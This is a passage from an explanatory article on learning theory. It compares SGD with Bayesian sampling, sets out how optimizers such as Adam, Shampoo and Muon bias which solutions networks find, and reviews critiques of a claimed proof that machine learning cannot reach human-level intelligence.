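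Guess-and-check would never find a network that fits 10,000 examples, so they estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process. As the layers of a random network get wider, the distribution of its outputs on any set of inputs approaches a joint bell curve, from which a computer can calculate the posterior directly.

SGD and the Gaussian process gave largely similar results. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both, and each function's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error on the 100 digits was 1.9% for SGD and 1.6% for the Gaussian process.

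Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement on pictures of clothes, film reviews and radar data, for convolutional and recurrent networks, and with Adam and three other optimizers. Adding a pooling layer, which is meant to help with images, made the most accurate function more likely under both methods. They concluded that the architecture is the main source of inductive bias and that the optimizer makes a "second order" difference. However, they could compare only functions common enough to appear in their samples, and the Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network rather than the finite ones they trained.

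### Guess-and-check against SGD

In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested whether good generalization depends on SGD by replacing it with searches that use no gradients. One search, guess-and-check, repeatedly drew all the network's weights uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network fit the training examples. They ran it on LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 weights, which had to tell two classes of picture apart after 2 to 32 training examples. The network could fit those examples and still misclassify all 10,000 test pictures, yet the networks found by guessing did about as well on the test as those trained by SGD.

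That comparison matched networks with similar training losses, after rescaling their weights. Chiang and colleagues say SGD would do much better without this matching. For larger training sets, they used searches that improve the weights by trial and error. These also did about as well as SGD, but Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, since such searches don't sample at random.

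Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the similarity to poor starting weights. Weights between −1 and 1 produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the labels are right, and SGD nearly stops. With these weights and 16 examples of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new digits and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check didn't improve, because shrinking all the weights in a layer of this network doesn't change the network's answers.

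Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fit the training data, but further training nearly always improved their accuracy on new data. Wider networks helped SGD but hardly affected guess-and-check, while extra depth tended to hurt both.

### Tests since 2025

The early guess-and-check experiments used very little data, because even a yes-or-no function chosen by coin flips matches 32 labels only once in four billion tries. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a method from statistical physics to reach 600 examples in ten classes. Their program moves randomly through the weight settings and avoids levels of accuracy that it has already visited often. The amount of avoidance needed to visit every level equally reveals each level's volume. They allowed only weights of +1 and −1 so that volume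 would be a simple count of weight settings.

The table gives the accuracy on new pictures for the basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. Both gradient methods used Adam, one on all the data at once and the other on small batches.

| Pictures | Training examples | Random sampling | Full-batch training | Small-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
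| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothes | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothes | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothes | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that its advantage generally shrinks as data grow. They think this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used more data and found that typical low-loss networks often matched or outperformed those trained with carefully tuned SGD.

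The trend is less clear than that. Between 300 and 600 examples, the advantage of small-batch training grew in three of the six combinations of network and data set. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On digits, with 30 examples, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. But on clothes, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

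Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study how well a network built as a product of matrices can fill in a table of numbers from a few measurements, when the whole table follows a small number of patterns. They prove that as the network gets wider, guess-and-check, which draws random weights until some fit the measurements, becomes no better than drawing weights without looking at the data, whereas gradient descent is known to do well.

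The reason is easiest to see with two matrices. Each entry of their product is a sum over the hidden units. With many units, the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so fitting the measured entries gives no information about the others. Depth has the opposite effect, because a product of many random matrices approaches a single simple pattern. Alexander and colleagues prove that guess-and-check becomes perfect with enough depth and suitable scaling.

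### Small networks inside large ones

Guess-and-check can also do well in ordinary networks if a small network can compute the target. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers a network with D layers of W units, and a target that a smaller network with d layers of w units can compute. The large network can imitate the small one by using only w units in each layer. Each of these units has W incoming weights, so about wWD weights have to be close to particular values, and the rest are free. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, that is 100,000 of about ten million weights.

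If each constrained weight has a chance of 1/q of being close enough, the good networks take up at least a fraction q^(−wWD) of the volume. A network with error rate ε fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Bad networks therefore become rarer than good ones once εn exceeds wWD · ln q, so a random network that fits the data typically has an error of at most about

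ε ≈ wWD · ln q / n.

Madhow and Wang prove a bound of this form, in which ln q grows at most in proportion to d, up to logarithmic factors. The sampler doesn't need the size of the small network as an input. They also prove a weaker bound for data with some wrong labels. But for a fixed amount of data the bound becomes useless as W grows, so it doesn't contradict Alexander and colleagues' result on width.

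*A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, the slides of a talk by Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob, describes a similar result, that random weights favor functions a small circuit can compute. A Bayesian learner then needs little data to learn such a function, even if the network is arbitrarily large. The result has other important caveats, but it also holds only for certain ways of scaling the prior. The usual scaling can turn a very wide network into a Gaussian process, which has no such preference for small circuits.

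### Few examples but too many guesses

In a discussion of the slides, a reader asked whether the result means that a network with tens of layers and thousands of units per layer can learn the XOR of 1,000 bits, which needs a circuit of only about 2,000 gates. Hänni replied, "yes for bayesian learning, no for gradient descent". Gradient descent can learn the XOR of all the bits from starting weights of +1 and −1, so the "no" applies to the XOR of a random subset of the bits when training uses only approximate averages.

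The answer is no for the parity of a random subset of the bits when training uses only approximate averages, but gradient descent can learn the parity of all the bits from starting weights of +1 and −1.

The gap between the two learners comes from computing time. In the example with 100,000 constrained weights, if q is 10, the formula gives an error of 10% after about 2.3 million examples. But guess-and-check might need 10 to the power 100,000 guesses to find a network that fits those examples. The number of guesses is so much larger because it depends on the volume itself, while the number of examples depends on the volume's logarithm.

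The gap between SGD and exact Bayesian inference is even wider for pseudorandom functions, such as ciphers. If such functions exist, no efficient training procedure can learn to predict them, but an exact Bayesian learner with a circuit prior could do so from a feasible number of examples. SGD therefore cannot match exact Bayesian inference on every function that a small network can compute.

Mingard and colleagues' method could not have detected this difference. Their Gaussian process in effect fits weights on features fixed in advance, and such methods need steeply more examples as the number of bits in a parity grows. On parities of many bits, both the Gaussian process and SGD would fail, but exact sampling from a suitable finite network would succeed.

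Vaintrob points out in the same discussion that ordinary training by gradient descent does learn XOR "with advice", where the network must also output intermediate answers (the XOR of each pair of bits, then of each group of four, and so on). In early experiments with 16 bits, the network first learned the XORs of four and eight bits and then combined them.

### The order of learning

An exact Bayesian learner ends with the same posterior whatever order the data arrive in. Each example removes the functions that don't fit it, and the order of removal doesn't change which functions remain. In the threshold-unit example, "always 0" has a posterior of 71% whichever of the three labels comes first.

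SGD is path-dependent because each step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. With a staircase function, for example, learning the first term gives the gradient a detectable signal for the next. A Bayesian learner doesn't need these intermediate steps because it compares complete functions. Showing easy examples first can therefore help SGD find a function it would otherwise miss, but the order of the examples doesn't change a Bayesian learner's final posterior.

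Early steps can also confine later ones. Paths of low loss often connect solutions from separate training runs, but the noise in SGD can keep a network from moving along them from one solution to another. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) placed networks at points along such paths and let training move them only along the path. The noise pushed them towards flatter stretches, so a sharply curved stretch acted as a barrier even where the loss was low, and a crossing was extremely unlikely. Adam and SGD with momentum responded to the curvature more strongly than plain SGD.

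This doesn't by itself refute Mingard and colleagues, who make a claim about how often each function appears over many runs. Even if each run stayed near the first solution it reached, the runs together could still match the posterior. The match would then depend on which starting weights lead to which solutions, because no single run explores them all.

### Where the two might agree

One middle position is that SGD and Bayesian sampling agree near a particular solution and on simple functions, but differ on functions without learnable intermediate steps.

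Some theory supports the local claim. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyzes SGD with a constant learning rate, which moves toward a minimum and then fluctuates around it. With the right settings, the weights it visits approximate a posterior around that minimum. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares SGD with Langevin dynamics, a standard sampling method that adds random noise to gradient steps. SGD would match Langevin dynamics if its noise had the same strength everywhere and in all directions.

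In practice, gradient noise is stronger in directions where the loss curves steeply. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), this typically draws SGD towards flat regions, which also have a large volume, but uneven noise in the labels can reverse the effect. So even near one minimum, SGD agrees only approximately with Bayesian inference.

The claim about simple functions depends on the amount of data. Telling a 0 from a 7 is among the simplest image recognition tasks, yet with 16 examples SGD beat random sampling by more than 13 percentage points. The agreement Mingard and colleagues found was with 10,000 examples, and with that much data two reasonable learners have far less room to differ.

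The last part of the position is the best supported, since SGD and a Bayesian learner clearly disagree on parities and ciphers, but we don't know how much this matters in practice. Even people who use parity to argue against the Bayesian picture concede that it doesn't show that realistic tasks are like this. A modern network may never need to find anything like a large hidden parity. If it does, it may already have learned the necessary steps from simpler problems, on which SGD and a Bayesian learner might agree. The solution it builds from those steps could work well and still be longer or clumsier than the one a Bayesian learner would prefer. The direct comparisons so far can't settle this, because they use small networks on tasks such as classifying pictures and film reviews, which don't obviously require a long chain of dependent steps.

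## Which solution the optimizer picks when many fit the data

When many settings of the weights fit the training data, the update rule helps determine which one the network ends up with. Researchers call this the optimizer's implicit bias because it isn't written into the loss. It can appear even in a model with two weights.

### Two weights and one example

Suppose the model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights start at zero, and the only training example has the input (2, 1) and the right answer 2. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit this example exactly, so there are infinitely many solutions.

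Each slope is proportional to the matching input, so gradient descent moves w₁ twice as far as w₂. With small steps, it stops at (0.8, 0.4). Sign descent uses only the sign of each slope and moves every weight by the same amount, so it stops at (2/3, 2/3). A third rule multiplies each slope by the current size of its weight, so small weights hardly move. This rule can't leave zero, so we start both weights at 0.01.

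| Update rule | Final weights | Prediction for (2, 1) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.8, 0.4) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Sign descent | (0.67, 0.67) | 2 | 0.67 |
| Slope times size of weight | (0.95, 0.10) | 2 | 0.10 |

More training wouldn't bring the three solutions closer together, because the loss and gradient are zero at each. Gradient descent found the solution nearest to zero in ordinary distance. Sign descent found the one whose largest weight is as small as possible, and the third rule found one that gives the second input almost no weight. Which solution predicts best on new inputs depends on the true function, which one example isn't enough to determine. The solution also depends on the starting weights. From (0, 1), gradient descent ends at (0.4, 1.2).

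### What Adam, Shampoo and Muon do to a gradient

Sign descent is Adam without the running averages. Adam keeps a running average M of each weight's slope and a running average V of the slope's square, and it moves the weight by M/√V times the learning rate. If the slope stays the same, M/√V is +1 or −1, whatever the slope's size. If the slope keeps flipping between +1 and −1, M is close to 0 while V is 1, so the weight hardly moves.

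Shampoo and Muon treat a layer's weights as a matrix. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its gradient G has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Multiplying G by (1, 1) gives (4, 4), and multiplying G by (1, −1) gives (2, −2). The gradient therefore has a strength of 4 in the direction where both inputs rise together and 2 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The table shows what each optimizer subtracts from the weights on its first step, before multiplying by the learning rate.

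| Optimizer | Rows of the first step | Strength along (1, 1) | Strength along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (3, 1), (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |
| Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Shampoo, Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Adam makes the four entries equal and in this case loses the weaker direction altogether. Muon makes the directions equal.

Shampoo takes the same first step but computes it differently. It adds up GGᵀ over all steps so far to get a matrix L, adds up GᵀG to get a matrix R, and uses L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4) as its update. Later steps differ because Shampoo moves less in directions where past gradients were large. Muon works without keeping these sums. On every step it takes a running average of gradients and uses a few matrix multiplications to reset all the average's strengths to about 1. Engineers usually leave some weights, such as those of the output layer, to Adam or SGD, so a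 "Muon" run normally involves two optimizers.

In the two-weight model, the gradient is a matrix with a single row, so Muon changes its length but not its direction. Muon therefore ends at the same point as gradient descent, (0.8, 0.4).

### Functions that training can reach

Pascanu and colleagues argue that such preferences limit training to some of the functions a network can compute. A recurrent network, for example, can in principle carry out any computation. But its gradient often shrinks almost to nothing over long sequences, so they suggest that gradient descent may never find some of the programs the network could run. This argument is plausible, but it is not a theorem like those on parities.

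They would like researchers to design optimizers to produce particular kinds of solutions, even if training takes longer. The third rule in the two-weight example is one of their suggestions, adapted from an earlier method called Powerpropagation. Under this rule, small weights hardly move, so training leaves many of them close to zero, and engineers can delete those with little effect on accuracy.

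Pascanu and colleagues raise the objection that a change to the network could have the same effect as a change of optimizer. Suppose we write each weight as w = v² and run plain gradient descent on v. The slope for v is 2v times the slope for w, and a small change in v changes w by 2v times as much. So w moves in proportion to 4v², or 4w, times its own slope, which is the third rule with a learning rate four times as large. Whether we attribute the effect to the optimizer or the architecture therefore depends partly on how we write the weights. Pascanu and colleagues reply that changing the optimizer is sometimes easier, for instance when fine-tuning a large model whose architecture is already fixed.

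### Forgetting earlier tasks

A network that learns one task and then a second often gets much worse at the first. Pascanu and colleagues think the optimizer is partly responsible, because SGD and Adam adjust each weight as if the others would stay fixed. In the two-weight example, w₁ could correct the error alone by rising to 1, and so could w₂ by rising to 2. If both did, the output would be 4, and training would have to undo half the change. Shampoo takes some account of how weights interact, so Pascanu and colleagues expect it to waste less movement, store each task in fewer directions and leave more of the network free for later tasks.

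They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A network with one hidden layer learned three versions of the digits in turn, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately and gave all three the same starting weights in each of ten trials. At the end, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy over the three versions. In the network they examined, the hidden layer's activity was also concentrated in fewer directions, as they had predicted.

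In the second experiment, a network saw only 0s and 1s for one pass through the data, then only 2s and 3s, and so on. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair of digits. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo the network also forgot, but it kept some accuracy on the earlier pairs.

These networks are very small, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. The results do show that the optimizer can change how much a network forgets. They are weaker evidence for the explanation, because Shampoo and Adam differ in more than how much movement they waste.

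### One component at a time, or all together

Muon's equal treatment of directions is a disadvantage in at least some small networks. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) traces this disadvantage to the order in which a network learns. Its theory uses Spectral GD, a simplified version of Muon that follows the same rule as egalitarian gradient descent.

The simplest case is a network of two layers with no nonlinearity between them. Suppose the target has two independent components, with strengths s = 4 and s = 1. Let a be the weight that each layer gives to a component, so that the network reproduces it with strength a². The slope for one layer is the other layer's weight times the remaining error. In the limit of small steps, a therefore changes at the rates

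gradient descent: a · (s − a²),

Spectral GD: 1, until a² = s.

If a starts at 0.01, gradient descent at first multiplies it by a constant factor per unit of time, and this factor is much larger for the stronger component. When the stronger component has reached 90% of its final strength, the weaker one is still at about 0.2%. Spectral GD raises both at the same speed, so it finishes the weaker component after about one unit of time and the stronger one after about two.

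Gradient descent passes through a series of simple approximations, adding a component only after it has nearly finished learning the stronger ones. Researchers call this a simplicity bias. Learning this way is slow because the loss hardly changes while the next component is still tiny. Muon gains much of its speed by avoiding these delays.

Whether simplicity helps depends on which feature is stronger. Dragutinović and colleagues added one pixel to each MNIST digit, and the pixel's position revealed the label. They trained convolutional networks on these images and tested them on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was fairly faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon because it learned the digits' shapes first. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better.

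### A shared rule or a list of cases

The routing task tests whether a network learns a rule that several tasks share. It has seven input sources and seven output sources. Each input source has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and each number has the same correct answer for every pair of input and output sources. Each source has its own layer of weights, but all signals pass through one shared middle layer. The network is trained on only 14 of the 49 possible pairs.

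SGD and Spectral GD both reduced the training loss to essentially zero. The network trained with SGD also gave the right answers for pairs it had never seen, but the network trained with Spectral GD did poorly on them because it had memorized the 14 training pairs separately. A solution shared by all the training pairs receives gradient from every one of them, so under SGD it grows faster than a solution for any single pair. Spectral GD removes this advantage by setting all the gradient's singular values to 1.

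Dragutinović and colleagues looked for the same effect in a small transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers. They trained it on steps of +1, +2, +3, −1 and −3. With SGD it could count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of +2, but with Muon it could not. Models trained with Adam and AdamW also failed, so the result doesn't favor the usual optimizer for language models over Muon.

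The transformer result is also fragile. SGD lost its advantage when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, normalized the signals between layers, or added the usual fully connected layers. Language models normally have all three. Presenting the steps in a planned order did not help Muon. AdamW did learn the missing step when the researchers let it update only a few weights at first and released the others gradually, though this depended heavily on the learning rate.

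### Evidence that Muon learns better features

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (June 2026), Ruan, Zhang and colleagues judged Muon much more favorably. They trained two image networks, the convolutional ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-S, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and two sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, on web text. They then tested the image networks on photographs with noise, blur and similar damage, and the language models on text with typing errors. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better.

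| Model and test | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on damaged photographs | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on damaged photographs | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 (124 million weights), perplexity on misspelled text | not tested | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 (354 million weights), perplexity on misspelled text | not tested | 33.6 | 31.9 |

Networks trained with Muon also transferred well to new tasks. Ruan and colleagues froze the image networks and trained only a new output layer to classify satellite images, dishes, flowers or cars. Muon matched or beat the other optimizers in all eight combinations of network and task. The language models trained with Muon also had lower perplexity after fine-tuning on three sets of instructions, although the researchers used Adam for all the fine-tuning.

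The comparison gives each optimizer the same amount of training instead of training each to the same loss. If Muon learns faster, its models may have reached a lower loss by the end, and models that do better on clean data usually do better on damaged data too. Some of Muon's advantage may therefore come from its speed. In the convolutional network, Muon beat SGD by only 0.3 percentage points on average and was slightly worse on blurred pictures.

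Ruan and colleagues do prove a result at equal loss, for a one-layer classifier. The classes fall into groups, as breeds of dog do, and each input has one feature of strength a for its group and another of strength b for its class. The network can reduce its loss by separating the groups from each other or by separating the classes within a group. With n classes in each group, the ratio of the first kind of separation to the second is

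Muon: √(a²n + b²) / b,

Adam: 1 + an/b.

If a = b and n = 100, this ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. Adam relies mostly on telling the groups apart, while Muon relies more than Adam does on telling the breeds apart. At the same loss, Muon therefore leaves a wider average gap between the score of the right class and the highest score among the wrong classes. The theorem applies when the numbers of groups and classes are large, and it leaves out the running averages of both optimizers.

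The classifier and routing results conflict less than they first appear to. Muon learns weak components early in both cases. In the classifier, the weak component distinguishes similar classes and is useful on new data. In the routing task, learning everything at once lets the network memorize cases before it finds the rule behind them. The studies also compare Muon with different optimizers. Dragutinović and colleagues mostly use SGD, while Ruan and colleagues left it out of their language tests because it doesn't train language models effectively.

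The most desirable kind of internal representation is harder to identify. Pascanu and colleagues credit Shampoo's success to activity in fewer directions, whereas Ruan and colleagues credit Muon's to activity spread over more, even though the two optimizers are closely related and take the same first step. In ViT-S, the effective number of directions, averaged over layers, was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. The number of directions is probably not a good measure of quality by itself, since a network may need both spare capacity for later tasks and enough variety to be useful in them.

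### Equal error with different functions

Two networks can have the same average error and still compute noticeably different functions. For example, if the right answer is 10, predictions of 9 and 11 have the same error but differ by 2. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) measured how much this happens in forecasts of volatility, the size of a share's daily price swings. They trained four kinds of network on S&P 500 shares with SGD, Adam and Muon, and ran each of the twelve combinations 13 times. For each combination, they separately tuned the learning rate and the weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step.

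The errors were nearly the same for all combinations, and 59 of the 66 pairwise comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. A simple linear formula using averages over several periods did slightly better than all the networks, so there was little more in the data for a better network to learn.

To separate the optimizer's effect from chance, Cortesi and colleagues then trained networks from identical starting weights on identical batches, changing only the optimizer and its settings. They compared three pairs of optimizers on each of four architectures. In eleven of the twelve comparisons, switching optimizers changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as rerunning either optimizer did. The exception was Adam against Muon in the transformer, where switching made no more difference than rerunning. Across the comparisons, the two networks' predictions differed by 5% to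 17% of the typical forecast error, but the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

Among the LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, those trained with Adam relied more on the most recent days, while those trained with Muon gave more weight to an earlier period. The differences also affected portfolios built by ranking shares by forecast volatility. These portfolios earned similar returns for their risk, before trading costs, but the amount of trading they required varied by up to 58%.

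Such differences are easier to find in volatility forecasting, because the data are noisy and many functions fit them about equally well. With cleaner data, the learned function would depend less on the optimizer. Because the optimizers were tuned separately, some of the effect may also come from the learning rate or weight decay rather than the update rule.

### Solutions with no path between them

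Different optimizers can also reach solutions with no zero-loss path between them. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove this for AdamW and Muon on a network with two hidden ReLUs in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*.

In this construction, the inputs come in opposite pairs, x and −x, and every right answer is nonzero. The network's two ReLU units have no added constant, so a unit that is on for x is off for −x. One unit must therefore be on for x and the other for −x. With many pairs, there are many ways to divide the inputs between the two units. Moving from one division to another changes which unit is on for some x, so a unit's weighted sum for that x must pass through zero. When it does, that unit is off for both x and −x, and the other unit can be on for only one of them. The network then outputs 0 for the remaining input. If the right answer there is 1, half the squared error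 is ½, so the loss must reach at least ½ somewhere on any path between the two divisions.

Weight decay determines which division each optimizer can reach. Every step, it pulls each weight w toward zero by λw, for a small constant λ, while Adam's update is at most about 1. A weight larger than 1/λ therefore shrinks. Earlier proofs show that if AdamW converges, no weight exceeds 1/λ, and that if Muon converges, no weight matrix stretches a vector by more than a factor of 1/λ. Zhang and colleagues choose data for which these two limits allow different divisions. On this data, solutions from the same optimizer are connected, apart from swapping the two units, but solutions from different optimizers are not.

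The proof of a barrier depends on the network being so small. In a wide enough two-layer network, all the solutions with zero loss form one connected set. The weight decay determines whether the parts of this set that AdamW and Muon can reach overlap.

In GPT-2 models with about 50 million weights, Zhang and colleagues found a low-loss path between an AdamW solution and a Muon solution. Loss rose substantially along a straight line between the two models, so they first matched up equivalent parts of the models and then trained a midpoint for the path to bend through. The loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end and 3.48 at the Muon end, and it never exceeded 3.55 at the points they report. The singular values of one layer's weight matrix became steadily more even along the path from AdamW to Muon.

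### Does the choice matter more in larger models?

The loss of a network often falls as a power of its size N:

L ∝ N^(−α).

Forecasters usually assume that the exponent α depends only on the architecture and data. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Jain and Ramani present evidence that it also depends on the optimizer. They used random-feature regression, which trains only the output weights and leaves the hidden units' weights at their random starting values. On data with statistics similar to those of natural language, α was about 0.12 for gradient descent and 0.31 for the natural gradient, which rescales each step according to the curvature of the problem.

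This difference would matter a great deal if it held in general, because halving the loss would take a model about nine times as large with an exponent of 0.31 but more than 300 times as large with an exponent of 0.12. Jain and Ramani caution that it is unknown whether the result carries over to large language models, where recent evidence suggests that the advantage may shrink with scale. Their model also leaves out feature learning, where Muon and SGD differed in the other experiments. Because the features are fixed, the loss is bowl-shaped. If the data determine a single lowest point, both methods would eventually reach it, so the gap in exponents may partly reflect how far each one gets in a limited time.

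*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) measured the advantage on language models by comparing ten optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, over a range of training lengths. The fastest, including Muon, all worked with whole matrices, but their speed-up over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times in the smallest models to about 1.1 times in the largest. A better exponent would normally produce savings that grow with size, so this is evidence against applying the random-feature result directly to language models, though 1.2 billion weights is still small by current standards.

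Wen and colleagues attribute many of the larger claimed speed-ups over AdamW, of 1.4 to 2 times, to uneven tuning. The best settings for one optimizer can be poor for another, so a researcher who tunes a new optimizer carefully but copies AdamW's settings from an older project will overstate the gain. Comparing optimizers partway through training can also mislead, because researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and the optimizer that was ahead can fall behind as this happens.

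Ruan and colleagues cite reports that Muon trains models nearly twice as fast as Adam and SGD, and they list DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and GLM-5 among the large language models trained with it. Its use in these models suggests that Muon works at scale and that developers found it worthwhile, but doesn't establish that the models can do anything they couldn't have done if trained somewhat longer with AdamW.

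Most large comparisons can't answer that question because they measure the final loss or the time needed to reach a given loss. If two optimizers differed only in speed, a speed-up of 1.1 would mean AdamW could produce an equivalent model with about 10% more training. But the volatility forecasts show that equal loss doesn't guarantee equivalent behavior. Dragutinović and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Liu, Wang and Zhang in which GPT-2 models trained and fine-tuned with Muon memorized more than those trained with Adam or SGD. A direct test would be to train two large models to the same loss with different optimizers, each carefully tuned, and compare them on problems unlike their training data.

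## Claimed proofs that machine learning cannot reach human-level intelligence

Some researchers claim to have proved that no optimizer or other method of learning from data can produce a system with human-level intelligence. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) published the best-known claimed proof in the peer-reviewed article *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They call it the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions.

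### Dr. Ingenia's task

Dr. Ingenia can sample examples of human behavior, each consisting of a situation and something a person did in it. A learning method has to turn these examples into a program that behaves like a person in new situations. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits, and a behavior is a string of some fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s contains the ones that people might show in situation s. The method must find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, for which

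Pr over s of [A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the chance that the program acts like a person in a random situation. The fraction is the chance that a behavior picked at random would be human-like. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n.

Suppose there are eight possible behaviors, and two of them are human-like in any given situation. Random choice then succeeds 25% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n, a program passes if it succeeds 26% of the time. The method only has to find such a program in one run out of 100.

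The other conditions also favor Dr. Ingenia. The examples contain no errors or bias. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that cognition is a form of computation and that a suitable program exists. They let Dr. Ingenia use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

The theorem is that no method can solve AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. It covers SGD, Adam, Muon and gradient-free methods, so if it applied to real AI development, a better optimizer would not help.

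### The proof

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives a size limit k and a supply of random examples, each a string of n bits with a yes-or-no label. One of two statements is true, and the solver has to decide which:

1. Some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly.
2. No program of at most k bits, however slow, predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin flip.

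Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is NP-hard, although it looks easy. An efficient method for doing so would give efficient methods for every problem in NP.

Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver treats the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, sets K equal to k, runs the learning method many times, and tests each resulting program on new examples. In the first case, a perfect program exists, so the method will almost certainly find a program that beats a coin flip. In the second case, there is no such program to find. The best test score therefore shows which case holds.

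The second statement rules out only programs of up to k bits, so a method that returned longer programs might beat a coin flip in both cases and therefore fail to distinguish them. The cryptographic results have no such limit on program length, but they require stronger assumptions.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that building human-like AI by machine learning is possible in principle but not in practice, because the computation required becomes astronomical as situations approach real-world complexity. They call existing systems "decoys". They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make the pieces and combine them would be a fast way to make the whole.

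### Which distribution?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) accepts that the formal theorem can be proved but denies that it concerns human behavior. He points out that the article he is criticizing uses one symbol for two different things. In the informal description, the examples come from the distribution of situations and human responses, but in the proof they can come from any distribution, including the artificial ones in Perfect-vs-Chance.

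The proof depends on the second meaning. A method that learned human behavior perfectly might still fail on Hirahara's artificial data, in which case it couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. So the theorem rules out a method that works for every distribution. It was already well known that some functions can't be learned efficiently, and Guerzhoy traces the point to a 1984 paper.

Human behavior is far from arbitrary. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and natural images are made of parts within parts, so a learner can rule out many distributions in advance. According to the Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024), van Rooij presented the theorem in a talk as showing that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models", a qualification missing from the paper's abstract. Every practical learning method makes such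 assumptions.

Guerzhoy sees several obstacles to repairing the proof. One is that nobody has defined "human-like" precisely enough to prove anything about the distribution of human behavior. Another is that a repaired proof would have to rule out the possibility of an inductive bias that suits human behavior as well as the bias of convolutional networks suits photographs. He doesn't claim that such a bias exists or that anyone will find it, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

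Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a program for human-like behavior exists. If it does, then, as with the fixed parities, there is also a very fast method that prints the program without looking at any data. This doesn't help an engineer, because nobody knows the program. But it means that NP-hardness, which concerns an infinite family of problems, can't show that one particular target is out of reach.

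### The same proof applied to photographs and people

Guerzhoy also tests the argument on a task that machines have already learned, labeling the photographs in ImageNet. If we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behavior" with "label", the mathematics stays the same, and the argument would imply that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. Neural networks have classified ImageNet well since 2012. With 1,000 possible labels, the theorem's standard would be slightly above 0.1% accuracy, and current networks exceed 80%.

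Van Rooij and colleagues expect their conclusion to seem at odds with experience. They reply that AI systems look human-like only in lenient tests, and that rigorous tests reveal large differences. Many of these differences may be real, but the theorem's standard is matching human behavior better than chance, and a system that differed from people in half of all situations would still do far better than chance.

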